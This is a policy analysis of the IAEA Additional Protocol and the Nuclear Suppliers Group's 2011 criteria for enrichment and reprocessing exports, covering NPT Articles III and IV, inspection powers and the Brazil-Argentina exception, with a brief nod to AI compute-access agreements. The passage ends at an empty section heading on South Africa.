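# Making peaceful-use benefits depend on the IAEA Additional Protocol, and what it implies for AI

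## What the Additional Protocol adds to ordinary nuclear inspections

The Additional Protocol is an agreement between a state and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes. Ordinary inspections mostly check that the nuclear material a government has reported is still where it should be. The protocol expands what the government must report and where inspectors may go, so that they can also look for undeclared activities, meaning nuclear work the state should have reported but did not. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the model text for these agreements in 1997.

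On the usual reading of the law, no state has to sign the Additional Protocol. Since the early 2000s, however, governments that export nuclear technology have tried to make it a condition of supply, which a buyer must meet before the exporting state permits the sale. Most states have signed, but Brazil has refused, and the exporters eventually accepted a substitute. This history now also interests people outside the nuclear field, because some proposals for international agreements on advanced AI would similarly offer chips, computing time or models to states that let inspectors in.

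### The bargain in the treaty

The exchange of peaceful nuclear benefits for non-proliferation promises goes back to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), all of which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty offers access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of negotiations on disarmament.

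Article III of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), requires each state without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, meaning inspection and accounting measures, "as set forth in an agreement to be negotiated and concluded" with the IAEA. These safeguards cover all uranium, thorium and plutonium of the relevant kinds in all the state's peaceful nuclear activities. The article's second paragraph bars every member from providing nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process, use or produce fissionable material, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under "the safeguards required by this Article". The treaty has therefore placed a condition on supply from the beginning, and the later disputes are about how much more a seller may ask for.

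Article IV deals with the benefits. Its first paragraph protects every member's "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy peacefully. Members hold this right "without discrimination", as long as they act "in conformity with Articles I and II". The main qualification is conformity with Articles I and II, which are the promises not to spread or acquire nuclear weapons, so a state that breaks them cannot invoke the right. The phrase does not mention Article III, which covers inspections. This gives a government some textual support for arguing that its right to a civil programme does not depend on any particular level of inspection. The support is limited, since Article III binds the same government independently of Article IV.

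The second paragraph of Article IV is looser. Members undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and those in a position to do so must help develop peaceful uses elsewhere, with consideration for poorer regions. A buyer can read this as a duty to sell, while a seller can point out that the text says "possible" and lists no technologies. The article does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, the two processes that can make either reactor fuel or material for a weapon.

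### What a comprehensive safeguards agreement covers

States meet their Article III duty through a comprehensive safeguards agreement based on a 1971 model. It works rather like a financial audit. According to the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016), the state gives the agency an opening inventory of its nuclear material and the design of each facility, keeps accounts and reports changes. Inspectors compare the reports with the operator's records, measure and sample the material themselves, and use seals and cameras to watch it between visits. They aim to detect in good time the diversion of a "significant quantity", which is enough material that the possibility of a bomb cannot be ruled out.

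On a routine inspection, inspectors may see the records and visit only the "strategic points" specified in advance for each facility. They may make some of these visits unannounced, but only to the same points. Many states with little or no nuclear material have a "small quantities protocol", which is separate from the Additional Protocol and suspends most of the detailed procedures.

Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the agency's own figures for 2025: nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 seals checked. The verifications average about 16 per state, though the real distribution is surely very uneven. A good part of the effort, certainly the seals and most of the cameras, goes into watching material the agency already knows about.

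Such an audit can miss a weapons programme that runs on undeclared equipment and material, even when the accounts for declared material balance perfectly. Iraq ran such a programme despite having joined the treaty and accepted comprehensive safeguards. Before the 1991 Gulf War, estimates put Iraq at least four or five years away from having enough fissile material for a bomb. After the war, David Kay, a senior IAEA inspector, told US senators that the true figure had been 12 to 18 months.

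The Board first responded by clarifying the law. In February 1992 it affirmed that the agency has the right and the obligation to verify that a state's declarations are both correct and complete. A declaration is correct if the reported material is what the state claims it to be, and complete if the state has left nothing out. Legally, ordinary safeguards had always covered undeclared material, but the agency had few tools for finding it.

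Even without the Additional Protocol, a comprehensive agreement lets the IAEA ask for a "special inspection" at additional places if it finds the state's information inadequate. It must first consult the state and get its agreement to access. Disagreements go to a dispute procedure or, in urgent cases, to the Board. The agency has seldom used this power. In 1992 it found inconsistencies in North Korea's declarations and demanded to see more. North Korea denied access, and the next year it announced that it was leaving the treaty.

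A longer review of the whole system was meanwhile under way. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) traces it from the Iraqi revelations to the creation in 1996 of Committee 24, the Board committee that negotiated the final text. Some ideas were dropped early, including a proposal that the agency verify certain imports. In May 1996 the director general sent the Board a draft protocol and a legal analysis, which separated the new measures the agency could take under its existing authority from those that required "complementary" authority. The protocol exists to supply that complementary authority, which matters to the later argument over whether states must accept it.

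### The wider declaration

A state with a protocol has to tell the agency about many things that are not nuclear material. They concern the fuel cycle, the chain of steps from uranium mine to spent fuel. Within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force the state must declare, among other things:

- research and development on the fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, wherever it takes place, if the government funds, authorises or controls it;
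- every building on each nuclear site, with its use and a map, whoever owns the building;
- the place and scale of certain kinds of manufacturing, such as making rotor tubes for centrifuges or assembling the machines;
- uranium mines and the plants that concentrate uranium or thorium ore, including closed ones;
- approved plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years.

The state updates most of this information by 15 May each year and reports exports of listed nuclear equipment every quarter. For private research on enrichment or reprocessing, the government only has to make "every reasonable effort" to find out and report.

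This information is valuable because the agency can make comparisons with it. According to the IAEA guidance, the agency compares the scale of a country's manufacturing with its needs and declared exports. If a factory makes more rotor tubes than the country's known plants could use, and the country has declared no matching exports, the agency has reason to ask where the extra tubes are going. When one state reports a shipment and the place where the buyer intends to use it, the agency can ask the buyer to confirm, and the buyer has 60 days to reply. A government that wants to hide a programme must therefore keep its declarations consistent with those of its suppliers, which it does not control.

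### Complementary access

The protocol's term for visits beyond routine inspections is complementary access. The grounds for a visit and what inspectors may do there depend on the type of location.

| Place | When the agency may go | What inspectors may do |
|---|---|---|
| Any place on a declared nuclear site | Selectively, without prior suspicion | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals |
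| Mines, ore plants, and stores of raw, exempted or waste material | Selectively, without prior suspicion | Look around, count and sample material, measure radiation, read material records |
| Declared places away from nuclear sites, such as a laboratory or centrifuge factory | To resolve a question or inconsistency | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, read production and shipping records |
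| Any other place the agency names | To resolve a question or inconsistency | Take environmental samples; look around and measure radiation if the samples do not settle the matter |

According to a 2020 fact sheet from the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), inspectors must give at least 24 hours' notice of a visit under the Additional Protocol, or two hours if they are already on the site. The two-hour notice matters most at a large nuclear complex, where an inspector on a routine visit can ask to see a nearby building and leave little time for anyone to empty it. The state may send escorts as long as they do not delay the visit.

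These powers have limits. The agency may not "mechanistically or systematically" check everything in the declaration, so complementary access cannot become a second round of routine inspections. In the last two rows of the table, a state that cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means. For a place outside the declaration, those means can include sampling nearby. The inspectors' rights are thus strongest around known nuclear sites and weakest at unknown locations, where a state that was careful to avoid detection would build a secret plant.

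Environmental sampling makes up some of the difference. Inspectors wipe surfaces or collect dust, soil or water, and laboratories search the samples for traces of nuclear material. Traces can remain long after the work that left them has ended, so the IAEA suggests that governments volunteer the history of old buildings on their sites before inspectors find traces and ask about them. The protocol provides for sampling over wide areas as well as at chosen spots.

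Under managed access, inspectors and the host state arrange a visit, at the state's request, so that inspectors can answer their question without seeing unrelated secrets. A state can request this to avoid spreading information that would help others build weapons, to meet safety or physical security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. US federal regulations give the examples of removing sensitive papers from offices and covering displays and equipment. Another method is a fixed route through a building. The arrangement must still let the IAEA obtain credible assurance that there are no undeclared nuclear materials or activities at the location. A state can identify sensitive places in advance, but this does not exempt them from access.

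### A secret centrifuge workshop under each agreement

Suppose a government sets up a workshop in an industrial suburb to make rotor tubes and assemble gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. No uranium enters the workshop, and the government plans to install the centrifuges in a hidden plant.

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement alone, the government does not have to report the workshop, because the reporting rules cover only nuclear material and the facilities that will hold it. The government must report the enrichment plant once it decides to build it, but a government bent on secrecy will not do so. Inspectors on routine visits have no reason to go to the suburb and no right to enter the workshop. If a foreign intelligence service tips off the agency, the agency can ask for a special inspection, but this requires consultations with the government, which will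 probably refuse.

With a protocol in force, the same workshop is on the list of manufacturing that the state must declare, and failing to declare it is a breach even before any uranium moves. If the state declares it, perhaps with an innocent explanation, the agency can compare the workshop's output with the country's needs. If the two don't match, the agency can visit, look at the machines and read the shipping records.

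If a state does not declare a centrifuge workshop, the agency needs a lead to find it, such as another country's report of an export, a satellite image, or a gap between declared research and visible purchases. It can then name the address and request access with 24 hours' notice. At an undeclared address, inspectors begin with environmental samples, which should be clean if the workshop has no uranium. Clean samples do not show whether the workshop makes centrifuges, so the protocol then allows inspectors to look around, but by that time the owners may have moved the machines. If the workshop were on a declared nuclear site, inspectors could see it at once on two hours' notice, without a lead.

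Under the protocol, a government hiding the workshop must lie in a formal declaration, which the agency can check against other sources. If inspectors ask to come in, the government must give an excuse for keeping them out. The workshop may still go undetected.

### The broader conclusion, and who has signed

Each year the IAEA evaluates what it knows about each state and draws a formal conclusion. If a state has only a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA can normally conclude at most that the state's declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. If the state also has a protocol in force and the evaluation is satisfactory, the IAEA can conclude that *all* of its nuclear material did. Specialists call this the broader conclusion. It is a judgement based on the available evidence, because inspections cannot prove that a country is hiding nothing.

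Signing the Additional Protocol does not automatically earn a state the broader conclusion. Of the 137 states that had both a safeguards agreement and the Protocol in force in 2024, the IAEA drew the conclusion for 75, including Morocco for the first time. EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), delivered to the IAEA Board in June by the EU's diplomatic service, again reports 75 states for 2025, with evaluations still under way for another 63. A state can also lose the conclusion for reasons outside its control. The IAEA could not draw it for Ukraine in 2025 because wartime conditions kept inspectors from some of the country's declared nuclear material.

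At the end of 2025, 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force. Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026, according to the EEAS statement, bringing the total to 146. In mid-2025, when the total was also 144, the IAEA (2025) counted 138 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. The other six were the five nuclear-weapon states and India, which do not have to accept safeguards on their whole nuclear programmes.

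That leaves a minority of states without a protocol, most of them probably of little nuclear importance. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counted 47 states at the end of 2024 that had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol. The important holdouts include Brazil and Argentina, which inspect each other through a joint agency, and Saudi Arabia, which wants to build power reactors and enrich uranium. Iran applied a protocol under the 2015 nuclear deal but stopped in 2021. Syria is also an important holdout, and the EU urged it to bring a protocol into force to rebuild confidence after unresolved questions about its past nuclear work (EEAS, 2026).

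A state that has held out against the Additional Protocol cannot easily negotiate a milder version. When the Board approved the model protocol, it made the text the standard for states with comprehensive agreements. The foreword to the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* says that these states' protocols "shall contain all of the measures" in the model. The Netherlands' protocol, as published by the Dutch government, repeats the model's list of declarations almost word for word. Governments can settle practical details with the agency, but they mostly have to accept or reject the protocol as a whole.

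### Is the protocol optional?

The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that strongly supports the protocol, states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not legally require it and calls it the accepted best practice. The EU instead describes a comprehensive agreement together with a protocol as "the current verification standard" under the treaty, and says the IAEA cannot do its job without the protocol.

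One can build a legal argument on the EU's position. Article III refers to the IAEA's "safeguards system" without limiting it to the system as it stood in 1968. The system's purpose is to verify that states keep their promises, and the IAEA Board settled in 1992 that this includes checking for material a state has not declared. If the agency cannot do so properly with the older tools, as it more or less concedes in its own guidance, then a state that withholds the newer ones is arguably falling short of the purpose of Article III. About three-quarters of states have joined the Additional Protocol, so having only the older agreement begins to look like an exception.

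The case against the EU's position seems stronger. Article III refers to an agreement that each state negotiates and concludes, and a state with a comprehensive agreement in force has done that. The 1996 legal analysis that Rosenthal and colleagues describe also counts against the EU's position, because the agency would not have needed complementary authority to obtain these measures if states had already owed them. The treaty also has an amendment procedure, under which a change binds only the members that ratify it. If a state's duty grew whenever the Board approved a new model text, the state would take on new obligations without ratifying them.

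A further difficulty is that the second paragraph of Article III forbids supply without "the safeguards required by this Article". If those safeguards now included the protocol, every sale of reactor fuel to a state without one would violate the treaty. Suppliers have not acted as if this were the case. The Arms Control Association points out that the United States concluded nuclear cooperation agreements with Argentina and Brazil that did not require the protocol, and that it has continued to encourage both countries to adopt it. The protocol's other supporters also rely on encouragement. In *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), from the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, Australia "calls on" the remaining states to act, which is wording governments usually use when they want something but cannot demand it.

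So the EU's phrase is best read as a claim about what good verification needs. The protocol remains legally voluntary. An exporter that insists on it is asking for more than the treaty requires and has to justify the demand on other grounds.

### Conditions on a right, an export and assistance

How hard that is depends on what the exporter threatens to withhold. A condition on the right itself would bar a state without a protocol from enriching uranium or running reactors at all. The treaty gives no supplier the authority to impose this. The Arms Control Association, which opposes American help for Saudi enrichment, acknowledges that Saudi Arabia may legally pursue it under the safeguards the treaty already requires. A rule against it would contradict the words "inalienable" and "without discrimination" in Article IV.

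A condition on a particular export is more limited. The supplier declines to license a certain technology, but the buyer keeps its right to develop it at home or look for another seller. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of 48 exporting states, adopted a rule of this type for enrichment and reprocessing in 2011. Article III sets a minimum for what suppliers must demand but no maximum. The buyer's best reply is that Article IV's promise of the fullest possible exchange means little if sellers can keep adding terms, particularly terms they do not apply to one another.

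Donors have the most discretion over voluntary assistance, such as training, grants or cheap finance. Article IV places a general duty to help on members that are able to, but it names no amounts, projects or recipients, so a government that turns down one request has not clearly violated it. Donors do not always use this discretion to require the protocol. The EU fully reinstated its general cooperation agreement with Syria in 2026, and the statement announcing this to the IAEA Board included a call for Syria to accept the protocol but did not make the reinstatement conditional on it.

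In practice these categories can overlap. If every capable supplier applies the same condition to a technology that the buyer cannot develop alone, refusing to export it has nearly the same effect as denying the right, even if the two are legally different. If several suppliers compete and only one imposes the condition, it may have little effect on the buyer. Saudi Arabia has invited bids for its first two power reactors from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies.

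## The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rule for enrichment and reprocessing exports

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2011 rule on enrichment and reprocessing exports is the closest the main nuclear exporters have come to jointly requiring the Additional Protocol. The group took about seven years to negotiate the rule, and its wording lets two members, Brazil and Argentina, qualify without a protocol.

### From "restraint" to a list of criteria

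The group grew out of meetings in London in 1975. India had tested a nuclear device the year before, which showed that a country could misuse technology supplied for peaceful purposes. In 1978 the group published guidelines with a "trigger list" of nuclear materials and equipment whose export triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards. At first the safeguards only had to cover the exported material or the plant concerned. Bowen (2021), in *Stronger International Safeguards as a Condition of Supply to Nuclear Energy Programs*, describes how the group raised this standard for its whole trade in 1992, five years before the Additional Protocol existed. From then on, a buyer without nuclear weapons had to have all of its nuclear material under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, with exceptions for existing contracts and for deliveries essential to the safe operation of existing plants.

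The 1978 guidelines asked suppliers to exercise "restraint" in enrichment and reprocessing exports and left them to decide what that meant. A government could claim to be exercising restraint whether it refused every request or approved a sale after some hesitation. This vagueness looked more dangerous in the early 2000s, after a smuggling network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan was found to have passed enrichment technology to North Korea, Iran and Libya.

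*Nuclear Suppliers Group and the IAEA Additional Protocol* (Hibbs, 2010) describes two proposals the United States made in response. In 2004 President George W. Bush called for suppliers to require the protocol from every state that imports items for a civil nuclear programme. His administration also wanted a complete ban on enrichment and reprocessing exports to countries new to these technologies. The ban would have permanently separated states that already had the technology from those that did not, however much inspection a country accepted. In 2008 Bush gave up the ban, and the United States took the lead in drafting export criteria instead. Criteria avoid a permanent division, at least in principle, because any state can try to meet them.

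### The 2008 draft and the failure of June 2010

The November 2008 draft, which negotiators called the "clean text", set out the conditions a country would have to meet to receive enrichment or reprocessing technology. Arms Control Wonk's *Additional Protocol and ENR Transfers* (2011), a blog post by the non-proliferation specialist Jeffrey Lewis, reprints the main criteria. The country would need a comprehensive safeguards agreement and either an Additional Protocol in force or "a regional arrangement approved by the IAEA which operates to achieve the same objective".

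The drafters wrote the alternative for Argentina and Brazil, the only members of the group that had refused to sign a protocol. The regional arrangement was ABACC, the agency through which the two countries inspect each other. In Hibbs's reading, supporters of the compromise thought it was worth excusing two countries to apply the protocol to everyone else. He disagreed. Suppliers were already following the draft in practice, so formally adopting it would gain little, and the exception would weaken the campaign to make the protocol the standard for all states.

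With Argentina and Brazil accommodated, South Africa was the only member still objecting to the protocol as a condition, although it had one in force itself. In 2009 the G8 countries began following the draft without waiting for the rest of the group, hoping to build momentum. At the annual meeting in June 2010, however, Turkey unexpectedly opposed any restrictions beyond those in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A year earlier it had objected only to a criterion about the "stability and security" of the buyer's region, which it feared suppliers would use against it. Some members offered to delete that criterion, but others refused and Turkey indicated that the deletion would not be enough, so the meeting ended without a rule.

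Outside specialists used the delay to argue against the regional alternative. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, argued that a regional arrangement could serve the protocol's purpose only if it gave the agency the same access and tools. In *NSG Should Lead By Example on Sensitive Technology Transfers*, Goldschmidt (2011) urged the group to delete any wording that treated such an arrangement as equal to the protocol. Lewis objected that Argentina and Brazil owe their non-proliferation promises to all members of the treaty, so inspecting each other cannot satisfy the other members. He also worried about imitation, suggesting that Algeria and Libya could copy the Argentine-Brazilian text and replace the names.

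### What the group adopted in 2011

The group's 46 members at the time reached agreement in June 2011 in Noordwijk, a Dutch seaside village. The official text is in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011). It keeps the word "restraint" but adds criteria that a buyer of enrichment or reprocessing technology must meet. The buyer should:

- belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and comply fully with it;
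- have no serious, unresolved breach of its safeguards agreement before the IAEA Board;
- follow the group's guidelines and report effective export controls to the UN Security Council;
- have an agreement with the supplier that covers non-explosive use, permanent safeguards and resale;
- promise agreed standards of physical protection;
- commit itself to IAEA safety standards.

A separate paragraph, 6(c), covers the protocol. Suppliers should authorise a transfer only if the buyer has "brought into force" both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a protocol that follows the model text, so signing them is not enough. A buyer can also qualify if, "pending this", it is working with the IAEA to apply "appropriate safeguards agreements", "including" a regional system for tracking and controlling nuclear material that the IAEA Board has approved.

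The final wording drops the draft's phrase about achieving "the same objective", which suggested that mutual inspection does the same job as the protocol. It also adds the words "pending this", which present the regional arrangement as something a state uses until it has a protocol. Both changes address the critics' main complaint, but Brazil and Argentina remained eligible, which was the practical purpose of the exception.

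The word "including" is ambiguous, but Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, in *The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers*, reject the reading in which it introduces a mere example. Under that reading, a country with only an ordinary comprehensive agreement could argue that it too is implementing "appropriate safeguards agreements", and the requirement for a protocol would exclude almost nobody. They explain that the group did not regard just any comprehensive agreement as sufficient and that the joint inspections under ABACC persuaded it. Their account is partly first-hand, since Richard Goorevich chaired the Consultative Group, the standing body that discusses the guidelines between annual meetings. Theirs is also the only reading that gives the paragraph any purpose, because the general guidelines already required a comprehensive agreement.

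The group also changed the criteria that had worried Turkey. Hautecouverture (2014) points out in *Où va le Groupe des fournisseurs nucléaires ?*, a French study of the group, that the 2011 text omits "stability and security" and the buyer's reasons for wanting the technology. Instead, it lets suppliers consider "any relevant factors as may be applicable" at their own discretion. Turkey thus avoided a written criterion that seemed aimed at its region, but a supplier can still refuse a sale on the same grounds.

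Suppliers may still refuse to sell to a country that meets every criterion. The next paragraph of the guidelines calls such countries "eligible" for enrichment exports and then limits what they should receive. For established enrichment methods, suppliers should withhold design and manufacturing know-how as far as practicable, and seek terms that prevent the buyer from copying the plant. They should also seek a binding promise not to enrich uranium above 20 per cent. This is a rather weak inducement to accept inspections, because a government that accepted the protocol in order to qualify would gain only the chance to ask for a plant it could run but not reproduce.

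### Which states the clause fits

Most states with a civil nuclear programme now meet paragraph 6(c) by having both agreements in force. South Africa already had both in force when it opposed the condition. A state must also meet the other criteria. India, for example, cannot qualify because it is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though the group exempted it from the general safeguards condition in 2008.

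The regional alternative helps only Brazil and Argentina. According to Bowen, the two regional arrangements that met the description in 2011 were ABACC, which covers those two countries, and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear organisation. Every Euratom member without nuclear weapons already has a protocol and does not need the alternative.

A country with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol in force and no regional arrangement does not meet the clause's conditions. Saudi Arabia and Egypt were in this position when Bowen listed the states without a protocol in June 2021. So was Belarus, which had signed a protocol but not brought it into force. Belarus belongs to the group, so at least one member that agreed to the clause did not meet it. Belarus presumably had no plans to buy an enrichment plant and so lost nothing by agreeing.

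Two governments that copied the ABACC text would face some obstacles. They would need the approval of the IAEA Board, whose members could see what they were doing. Lewis had wanted the suppliers themselves to approve any new arrangement. The 2011 text does not require that, but it includes a request that a supplier consult the other members about the non-proliferation terms before it begins a transfer, which would at least give them a chance to object. Jonas and colleagues add that the group's confidence rested partly on ABACC's long record, which a new arrangement would lack. When they wrote, nobody had called for one.

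### Whether "pending this" means a duty to sign

In ordinary English, something that applies "pending" an event is temporary, and the event is expected to happen. An American official could therefore tell Brazil that the suppliers had accepted it on the understanding that a protocol would follow. Hautecouverture reports that Brazil and the United States publicly interpreted the phrase differently after the meeting.

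Jonas and colleagues call the phrase an "expression of hope" that Brazil and Argentina will eventually conclude protocols, or at least adopt their most important elements. This is a notable concession, because they wanted both countries to sign and could have called the phrase an obligation.

The rest of the text also suggests that the buyer has no duty to sign an Additional Protocol. It contains no deadline and no request that the buyer sign one, open negotiations or declare an intention to do so. The drafters could have set a timetable, since they provided for a review every five years in the paragraph on enrichment. Paragraph 6(c) is also an instruction to sellers about when to grant a licence, so it would be an odd place for a promise by Brazil to the IAEA. Brazil joined the consensus, so it arguably accepted the expectation along with the exception, but the guidelines do not legally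 bind even the governments that adopt them.

The phrase probably matters more for what a supplier may refuse. If a government announces that it will never accept a protocol, its regional arrangement is hardly "pending" anything, and a supplier could reasonably conclude that the alternative no longer applies. If the government says instead that it might sign one day, under conditions that may never arise, the supplier has a weaker case for refusing. A state that wants to keep its options open therefore has a reason to avoid ruling out the protocol.

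### Whether the wording is still in force

The IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States*, which lists the successive versions of the guidelines, shows new editions of the part on nuclear exports in 2012, 2013, 2016 and 2019. The latest edition is dated 21 April 2026, according to slides the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) presented at the treaty's review conference in May.

The 2011 clause has very probably survived all of these revisions. Bowen quoted it as current in August 2021, when the 2019 edition applied. As for the 2026 edition, Tropepi told the review conference on behalf of the group's chair that the changes adopted from 2023 to 2025 concerned the lists of controlled items (*Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, 2026). He also mentioned a 2024 review of enrichment technology, which left the arrangements for new enrichment methods unchanged. The group has announced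 no change to the safeguards condition, and it would have been hard to quietly make a change that affected Brazil, which chaired the group in 2024.

### A veto for every member

The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, so any of its members, now 48, can block a new guideline. When the group negotiated making the Additional Protocol a condition of supply, the rule would have applied to two of its own members, Brazil and Argentina. They would not accept it until it included a way to qualify without the protocol. Turkey could then block a text that nearly all the other members were ready to adopt.

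Countries outside the group had no such leverage. The NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), a collection of official documents, reprints the group's acknowledgement that outsiders complain of requirements "which have been made without their participation". The group replies that it aims to prevent proliferation while making peaceful trade easier, and that its members have to give the same assurances when they import. That reply is true but incomplete, because the only alternative to the protocol in the 2011 rule fits two countries that were members when it was agreed. One defence of the exception is that nobody else outside Europe had a comparable inspection agency. Even so, two non-members with an equally good agency would have needed someone else to ask for the clause.

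Any member can veto a change to an existing rule. Brazil and Argentina can therefore block the removal of the regional alternative, as can supporters of the protocol requirement if others try to remove it. The text can stay in place for a long time even if it no longer reflects what most members want.

### What happens when a member departs from the guidelines

According to the group's own description of its work, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the guidelines are not legally binding. Members commit to applying them through national law, each government decides on its own export licences, and the group takes no collective decisions on applications. A company may still be bound in practice if its country has written the guidelines into law, because it cannot get a licence otherwise. A government that wants a sale to go ahead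 is less constrained, because it decides on the licence itself.

China's reactor sales to Pakistan are the clearest example of the limits of the group's voluntary guidelines. Pakistan does not have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which the group has required for such exports since 1992. When China joined the group in 2004, it reportedly declared that two reactors at Chashma fell under the exception for existing contracts. In 2010 it announced two more and claimed the same exception. Critics said this made the rule meaningless. China could have asked the group for an exemption, but because the guidelines are voluntary, it did not have to. Hautecouverture notes that asking would have meant persuading 47 other governments and risking a refusal. In 2021 Bowen still described Pakistan as a customer for Chinese reactors.

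Other members can protest in such cases, call for consultations, or reconsider their own trade with the country concerned. Since 2005 the group has had a procedure for moving towards suspending supplies to a buyer that violates its safeguards agreement, though each government still decides for itself. The group's description of its work includes no comparable procedure for a supplier that ignores the guidelines.

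The rules do have some effect. China fitted its sales under an existing exception, which a government indifferent to the guidelines would have had little reason to do. Russia similarly justified its 2001 fuel deliveries to India's Tarapur reactors as essential for safety. Hautecouverture also takes the bitterness of the 2011 negotiation as a sign of how important the guidelines had become. Turkey and Brazil would not have fought so hard over a text that they expected suppliers to disregard. The guidelines seem to make a controversial export more embarrassing and give a reluctant government a respectable reason to refuse. They are much less useful against a major supplier with a strong interest in the sale.

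Because the guidelines are not legally binding, willing members can also go further than the group. The guidelines reserve each supplier's right to add conditions "as a matter of national policy", and the G8 countries used this right when they began following the draft in 2009. While the group was still arguing, Goldschmidt proposed that the members in favour of the protocol write the requirement into their own laws.

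### Extending the condition to all major nuclear exports

Enrichment and reprocessing plants are a small part of the nuclear trade, and many supporters of the protocol wanted it to be a condition for reactors, fuel and everything else on the trigger list. Bush proposed this in 2004. A panel that advised the IAEA on its future, led by the former Mexican president Ernesto Zedillo, recommended it in 2008. The Vienna Group of Ten, made up of mostly European countries plus Canada, Australia and New Zealand, also recommended it before the treaty's 2010 review conference. The suppliers acknowledged in 2005 that they were discussing the idea, and in 2006 they adopted an "approach" to further discussions. According to Hibbs, they then set the idea aside until they had dealt with enrichment and reprocessing.

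They have still not agreed on it. The group's slides from May 2026 list only comprehensive safeguards agreements as the general condition of supply.

The wider rule is harder to adopt because it would interrupt existing trade. Suppliers were already cautious about enrichment and reprocessing exports in 2011, so they lost little business under the new clause. Power reactors, by contrast, need fuel and spare parts for decades. When Bowen examined the problem in 2021, three members of the group had operating power reactors and no protocol in force: Argentina (three reactors), Brazil (two) and Belarus (one). To introduce the requirement at once, all three would have had to vote to lose access to imports for these reactors until they brought a protocol into force, which can take years even for a willing government.

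Some members also had customers to protect. Russia was supplying Belarus and talking to Egypt about reactors, and China was supplying Pakistan. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, also resisted. It argues that the condition violates the right to peaceful nuclear energy in Article IV of the treaty. Two of its members, South Africa and Belarus, also belong to the suppliers' group. At the 2010 review conference, the movement rejected an EU attempt to have the protocol recognised as a condition of supply. The conference settled for encouraging governments to "consider whether a recipient State has brought into force IAEA safeguards obligations", wording that does not mention the protocol.

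Bowen suggests four ways to win over the reluctant members.

| Remedy | Whom it would spare | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse the wording of paragraph 6(c) for all exports | Brazil and Argentina | Does nothing for Belarus or Pakistan, and revives the argument about treating ABACC as an equivalent |
| Exempt contracts signed before a chosen date | Existing customers, depending on the date | Members may dispute which deals are old enough |
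| Add the protocol to the 1992 safeguards condition | Deliveries covered by the existing exceptions for safety and old contracts | The same disputes over old contracts |
| Announce the rule now and apply it some years later | States that are willing to bring a protocol into force in time | No relief for a state that refuses |

Bowen mentions three possible cutoff dates for exempting old contracts: the day the group adopts the new rule, the approval of the model protocol in 1997, and the date in the existing exception, which is 3 April 1992 or whenever the supplier later began to follow the guidelines. The adoption date would protect nearly all current business and so attract the most votes, but it would also give suppliers a reason to sign as many contracts as possible beforehand. The 1992 date would let the rule have an effect sooner but would meet more opposition. The Chashma dispute suggests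 that even a clear date would not prevent arguments, since China counted reactors announced in 2010 as part of an older arrangement.

Pakistan is an odd obstacle to requiring the Additional Protocol, because it already fails the 1992 condition and China continues to supply it by claiming an exception. Requiring the protocol would change little if that exception carried over, so China would have cause to object mainly if the new rule ended the exception.

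A delayed start would help most with countries such as Belarus, which had signed a protocol and only needed to complete the process. Bowen proposed January 2025 or 2027 as possible starting dates, and the first has passed without a rule. Delay would not help with Brazil, whose government does not want a protocol. Brazil would have the same reason to veto a rule that ended its fuel imports in five years as one that ended them immediately. Any version Brazil could accept would probably also need the regional alternative, and the group would then repeat the 2011 compromise on a much larger share of the trade.

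The protocol has spread without a general condition. Hibbs counted 101 states with the protocol in force in August 2010, compared with 146 now. Some of these governments may have signed with future nuclear purchases in mind, but most did not need a common export rule to persuade them. The general condition would now mainly affect the few countries that run or plan reactors and have no protocol in force. These include the countries whose own votes, or whose suppliers' votes, have kept the group from adopting the condition. Goldschmidt's proposal for national laws would avoid the veto, but buyers could still turn to Russia or China if those two did not pass such laws.

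## Why South Africa and Turkey accepted the protocol but opposed the condition

South Africa and Turkey both delayed the suppliers' rule on enrichment and reprocessing, although each already had the Additional Protocol it would require. According to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024), Turkey's protocol entered into force on 17 July 2001 and South Africa's on 13 September 2002, the day the government signed it. Both countries had protocols in force before most of the G8, which later pressed for the condition. Germany and France followed in 2004 and Russia in 2007. The United States brought its own protocol into force in January 2009, almost five years after President Bush proposed requiring one from every importer.

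South Africa and Turkey had accepted the protocol, so they were not opposing the condition to keep inspectors out. A state can accept inspections and still object when exporters make them a condition of trade, because exporters who can make one voluntary measure mandatory can do the same with the next.

### South Africa's defence of a voluntary measure

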